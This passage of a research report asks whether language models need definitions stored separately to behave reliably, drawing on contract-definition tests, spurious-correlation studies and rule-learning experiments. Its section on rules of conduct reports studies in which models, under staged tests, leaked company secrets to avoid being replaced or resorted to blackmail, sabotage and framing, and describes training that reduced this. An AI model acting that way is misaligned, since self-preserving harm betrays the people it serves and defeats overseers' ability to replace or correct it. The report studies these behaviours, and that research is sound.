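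The stored answer is open to challenge, though. The definition specifies which names are Trademarks, but not what counts as unauthorised use. In trademark law, selling goods under a confusingly similar name can infringe the original mark. So a lawyer could argue that the distributor must report the other company for misusing a listed name, even though the name that company uses isn't on the list.

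### Why definitions fixed only half the contract errors

GPT-5.6-terra got 320 of 1,500 questions about contracts wrong when it was not given the contract's definition. Adding the definition fixed 163 of these errors but introduced 83 new ones, so accuracy rose from 78.7% to 84.0%.

One reason may be that contract definitions often depend on other parts of the document. A definition that points to Exhibit A is of limited use to a model without access to that exhibit, and one question depended on an exhibit that was redacted from the contract. The results also depend on how the questions were built. On a separate set of 671 contract questions designed around the definitions, the original contract wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. The "about half" result therefore applies to one set of questions, and definitions may help more or less in contracts generally.

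Faulty answer keys could also explain many of the remaining errors. A language model drafted the questions and their keys from the source documents. Wu and Xiao had two other models check 20 questions from each of their four sources. Both models confirmed the key for 18 questions about invented vocabularies and 13 about contracts, but only 5 about a cryptocurrency exchange's documentation and 3 about Reddit communities. Wu and Xiao treat the last two sources as exploratory.

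One of them then answered 27 of these 80 questions without seeing the keys and checked the disagreements against the sources. The review supported 10 keys, found 14 questions invalid or impossible to settle from the source, and judged 3 borderline. One question treated a removal as compulsory when the contract only permitted it, and another offered only the letters A to D as options. The review deliberately included many questions on which the two models had disagreed, so 14 out of 27 does not estimate the overall share of faulty questions.

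Wu and Xiao report that removing the 14 faulty questions barely changed their results on which questions are hardest. This is little reassurance, because only six of the 14 were among the 1,500 contract questions, most of which nobody has reviewed. GPT-5.6-terra got 240 of the contract questions (16%) wrong even when given the definition. If 16% of the answer keys were wrong and the model answered those questions correctly, the faulty keys alone would produce that many apparent errors. That error rate is plausible, because the two checking models failed to jointly confirm 7 of the 20 contract keys they examined.

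## Whether reliable behaviour requires the separation

The two GPT models in Wu and Xiao's tests nearly always followed new definitions, although nobody has shown that they store definitions apart from everything else they have learned. This is surprising if one accepts a simple argument that reliable behaviour requires a separate store:

1. A system uses a concept reliably only if it is right about dissociating cases as well as ordinary ones.
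2. A system that doesn't hold the definition separately has only typical features to go on.
3. Typical features give the wrong answer on dissociating cases.
4. So a system that uses a concept reliably must hold its definition separately.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it means rejecting a premise. The standard of reliability in the first premise is reasonable wherever mistakes have serious consequences. A court can't use grey hair to decide who inherits under a will, though a shop can use it to guess who might buy a mug for grandmothers.

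A system that relies on typical features will fail on dissociating cases only if all the features it uses are misleading. A 39-year-old grandmother doesn't have grey hair, but her family may call her "Grandma", which is also typical. A system that combines many such features could classify her correctly without using the definition. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a visual puzzle with a grey template, for which OpenAI's o3 had to find the rule. The model's rule was to delete the most frequent colour, which picked out the template only because grey happened to be the most frequent colour in every demonstration. Such a substitute can pass many tests, but it will fail on a case where it gives a different answer from the real rule.

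The weakest premise is that a system without a separately held definition has only typical features to go on.

### Reading the definition or working it out

A model can read the definition in its prompt, as the GPT models did when told that π was 462. A defender of the argument could reply that the prompt is a separate store, rather like KRYPTON's TBox. That reply preserves the premise but weakens the conclusion, which then no longer covers how the model's weights are organised.

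Models seem to handle a stated rule somewhat differently from one they infer. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks such as naming a country's capital, either as an instruction or as a series of examples. They identified the 20 attention heads (smaller units within attention blocks) that contributed most under each kind of prompt. The two sets shared only 4 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 7 in Llama 3.2 3B.

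Davidson and colleagues then averaged these heads' contributions and added the result to the hidden states of a model given neither an instruction nor useful examples. Adding the signals from both kinds of prompt usually helped more than adding one, although in some models doubling a single signal worked about as well. This is a partial separation by source, between what the prompt states and what the model infers from examples, and it would apply equally to a definition and to a rule about capital cities.

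A model can also work out the definition as it reasons. If it writes "a grandmother is a woman with a grandchild" before it answers, it can check each case against that sentence. The information must be somewhere in its weights, but it could be mixed in with ordinary facts. Similarly, written reasoning reduced the content effect even though the directions for validity and plausibility still overlapped.

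### Birds and backgrounds

Image classifiers give the clearest evidence that a system can represent defining features without a separate definition. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studies networks that rely on *spurious correlations*, patterns that predict the right label in the training data but are unrelated to its meaning.

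The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Researchers trained a network on a version with no such exceptions. In the group of test images where it did worst, the network was right 38.4% of the time. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds without backgrounds. The first network could therefore recognise the birds, but the background often led it to the wrong answer.

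Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for an image is roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. For example, if positive scores mean "waterbird", a duck on grass might score +2 for the bird and −3 for the background. The total is −1, so the network classifies the duck as a landbird. If the background counted half as much, the total would be +0.5 and the classification would be correct.

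Their method, *deep feature reweighting*, changes these weights. It keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer with a new one, trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. They tested it on two image tasks and two language tasks:

| Task | Misleading feature | Worst group, before | After | Average, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
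| Blond or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| How two sentences are related | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fell because the misleading features are useful on typical examples, which dominate the average.

Hair colour is the best of these tests for this question because having blond hair is what makes someone blond, whereas a bird's shape is only evidence of its species. Blond men made up 1% of the training images, yet the network had learned enough about hair to classify people much better once its last layer was retrained.

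Before retraining, the defining features were decodable but didn't determine the answers. Retraining gave them more influence without creating a separate store for them. It didn't have to erase the misleading features either. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that retraining only the last layer leaves the misleading features as decodable as before.

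### When retraining the last layer is not enough

This works only if the defining feature reaches the last layer. The bird networks were first trained on a large general image collection, which may have taught them what birds look like. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tested networks without this earlier training, using images with a digit on top and a harder picture below. The networks usually learned the harder picture too, except when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the lower picture was a car or a truck, the hardest pair to tell apart.

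Retraining also did little to make networks rely on an object's shape instead of its texture. When shape and texture conflicted, it raised the share of images that a network classified by shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on images with altered textures raised it to 81.4%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer, and that using features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

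In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found a different problem when they applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones did.

| Image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch added | 65.0% | 98.6% |
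| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The retrained network missed far fewer cancers but raised many more false alarms on benign lesions without a patch. The 98.6% figure may be inflated. The researchers had to paste patches into malignant images for both retraining and testing, so the network may have learned to recognise pasted patches as a sign of cancer.

Le and colleagues also examined what individual units responded to. Some responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch, but others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can change the weight given to such a unit, but it can't recover what the unit would have shown about the lesion without the patch. The researchers caution that the maps they used to identify these responses may not be accurate.

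### Why the balance of examples matters

Later work suggests that last-layer retraining succeeds mainly because the new examples are more balanced. Earlier researchers had reported that it helped even when the new data had the same imbalance as the old. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no improvement over ordinary training when the balance was the same, and a large improvement when the new data were better balanced. In this report's terms, a network learns to rely on the defining feature from a good supply of dissociating cases.

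*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition under which a network learns the misleading feature first:

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

Here βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the misleading and defining features, and α is the share of examples in which the misleading feature agrees with the label. If α is 0.95, the network learns the misleading feature first when 0.9βˢ is greater than βᶜ. If α is 0.5, the multiplier on βˢ is zero instead of 0.9, so the network does not learn the misleading feature first, however strong it is.

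### Definitions that don't govern

Holding a definition separately isn't enough for reliable behaviour either, because a system can state a definition without applying it. LLaMA-2 did this after fine-tuning, as did other models in the potemkin study.

Evidence from people doesn't fully support either side. Adults usually classify numbers correctly even though irrelevant digits slow them down, which suggests that people can be fairly reliable without keeping the rule fully separate from other associations. Supporters of dual theories would credit this reliability to a separate core definition, but Lupyan's findings suggest that such a definition doesn't always control the answer.

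### Errors without warning

Mistakes that a model can't detect give better support to the argument for separation. When documents gave familiar words new meanings and DeepSeek V4 Flash didn't see the definitions, its confidence didn't indicate which of its answers were wrong. A model that kept track of which associations settle a word's meaning might detect that "Trademarks" in a contract needs a definition it hasn't seen. It would have to mark definitions in some way, like the red dots in the notebook, but it wouldn't have to store them separately.

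Interference also supports the argument, although some forms do more damage than others. A later step can separate two overlapping signals if both are readable, as with validity and plausibility. But once a unit has switched from representing the lesion to representing the patch, the information about the lesion is lost unless another part of the network still represents it. A system can therefore behave reliably despite overlap, as long as the defining information remains available until it makes its decision.

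### Learning a rule from examples

Training on examples alone may not be enough for a system that needs its definitions to govern its behaviour, because systems often learn something narrower than the rule behind the examples. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) tested a network trained to pick up new rules from examples, including rules for repeating an item between two and eight times. The network couldn't learn rules with more than eight repetitions. When the researchers left rules with four repetitions out of the training, it became unreliable on those too, although it had seen rules with fewer and more repetitions.

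Learning many rules together can also weaken each of them. Long, Dai and colleagues (*Internalized Experience*, 2026) trained a very small model, with half a billion weights, on records of actions and their results in invented worlds, then had it predict the result of an action in a new situation. On the same 200 questions about five types of action, accuracy was 98.7% after training on those five types alone and 47.7% after training on twenty, although the rules for the original five hadn't changed. The researchers used the same amount of training in both cases, so if the examples were spread evenly, each rule received about a quarter of the practice when there were twenty types. That could explain much of the fall without any interference between rules.

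More varied examples helped. In a related test of which actions are possible, Long and colleagues raised the number of distinct starting situations from 50 to 1,600 without adding training steps, and accuracy rose from 39.0% to 61.8%.

Variety matters most when it includes different rules for the same situation. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained models to judge board games from images under standard or inverted rules. Training on one version made them worse at the other. Training on both versions of tic-tac-toe and Reversi improved their judgements about two games they hadn't trained on, Connect Four and Dots and Boxes. A model that sees only one version can ignore the stated rule and rely on patterns learned from that version.

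### Adding the written rule

Stating the rule doesn't always help, because the model can use it instead of learning the skill that the examples were meant to teach. *Watch and Learn* (2026) trained a model to work out rules from demonstrations in images. Training raised its scores by 17.0 and 22.0 points when the prompts left the rule unstated, but by 12.1 and 12.3 when they included it. In another comparison, the untrained model scored 59.0, a model trained on stated rules without demonstrations scored 61.5, and one trained on demonstrations with the rule hidden scored 76.2. Since the test measured learning from demonstrations, these results don't show that examples are better than definitions for teaching a concept.

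*A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) studied models that write their own training material from a sheet of new rules, in some cases with a worked solution to draw on. Models trained on material written with and without the solution had similar ordinary accuracy, but differed by 24 to 35 percentage points in how often they could combine the new rules. Standard test questions can therefore miss a large difference in how well a model has learned a rule.

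### Rules for how a model should behave

The most detailed comparisons of rules and examples come from research on AI conduct. Learning rules of conduct from examples poses the same problem as learning definitions of words from examples, because any set of examples fits more than one rule.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a commitment to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The explanations in the documents determined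 how each copy generalised from the same examples.

The same method helped with more serious conduct. The researchers tested whether a model working as a company's email agent would do something harmful, such as leaking secrets, to avoid being replaced. Qwen2.5-32B did so in 68% of cases before the extra training and 5% after training on documents about the principles and then on examples. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 54% to 7%. Training only on examples that included written reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%, respectively. With enough of these examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, but training on the documents first greatly reduced the number of examples needed.

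Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the written principles. One had only five rules, another added reasons for them, and the third instead added detailed subrules that brought it to about the same length as the second. Both additions improved behaviour, but reasons were better at stopping a model from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons.

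In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that including reasons in training examples had a similar benefit. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that misbehaved in 22% of staged tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant's answers also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

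A much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about their own dilemmas, worked at least as well. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

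These studies also tested whether models that could state a rule followed it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of the constitution tended to blackmail less. Researchers at Google DeepMind, who applied similar methods to Gemini 3 Flash, found that early versions could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Training on examples could also teach a behaviour without the condition that calls for it. After training on conversations in which it was right to ask for clarification, one model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

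Training on documents about good conduct doesn't always have a lasting effect. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on documents about AI systems that behave badly. The copies differed on questions close to those documents, but after training in reasoning they behaved similarly in realistic tasks. This conflicts less with the other results than it seems to, because the documents described fictional scenarios rather than principles, and the later training included no examples of good conduct, which Li and colleagues had found important to their method.

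### Understanding as a matter of degree

The argument for separate storage treats a system as either holding a definition or having nothing better than typical features. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a more gradual picture based on research into models' internal workings. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each of which builds on the one before:

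| Kind | What the model has learned | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | To connect different descriptions of one thing | Recognising "the coloured bridge in SF" as the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | How things happen to be connected | Marie Curie was a physicist |
| Principled | A general procedure behind many separate facts | Solving new problems of a kind whose answers it had only memorised |

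Some networks abruptly come to understand a rule that nobody stated to them. They first memorise their training examples, then much later begin to answer new ones correctly, and their internal complexity falls as this happens.

In Beckmann and Queloz's scheme, conceptual understanding includes the links that define a concept, and understanding the state of the world covers factual links. But they describe both as associations recalled mainly by the MLP blocks through the same kind of operation, so their account separates definitions from facts by content, without giving them separate places in the network. Their example also shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. They list "furriness" among the definitive features of being a cat, yet a hairless cat is still a cat. They set aside whether the distinction is sharp.

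They also stress that a model can use several mechanisms in parallel for one task, which makes its understanding very unlike a person's. If one mechanism tracks the definition and another tracks typical features, whether the model "has" the definition matters less than which mechanism determines the output when the two conflict. Similarity may often determine it. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that people who had encountered a new verb in active sentences could use it in passive ones without any evidence of its meaning. The language models' success at generalising seemed to depend on similarity of meaning instead.

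### What each task requires

To be reliable in cases where the definition and the typical features give different answers, a system needs access to the defining information when it decides, and has to give it more weight than the typical features. None of the evidence shows that the two must also be represented in separate components or directions, although less overlap would help a system that has to answer without first reasoning in writing.

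What else the system needs depends on the task:

| Task | Separation required |
|---|---|
| Predicting what most instances are like | None |
| Classifying unusual cases under a word's ordinary meaning | The defining features are readable and outweigh typical ones |
| Applying a document's own definition | The local definition overrides the ordinary one, but only for that document |
| Noticing that a definition is missing | The system can tell which associations settle a word's meaning |
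| Updating a definition or a regularity in the weights | Each can change without disturbing the other |

The test for a governing definition also works for rules. *ICLWorld* (2026) is a set of 160 tasks for software agents and robots. Each task has three versions that require different behaviour in the same situation, so an agent that acts from habit can succeed in at most one version.
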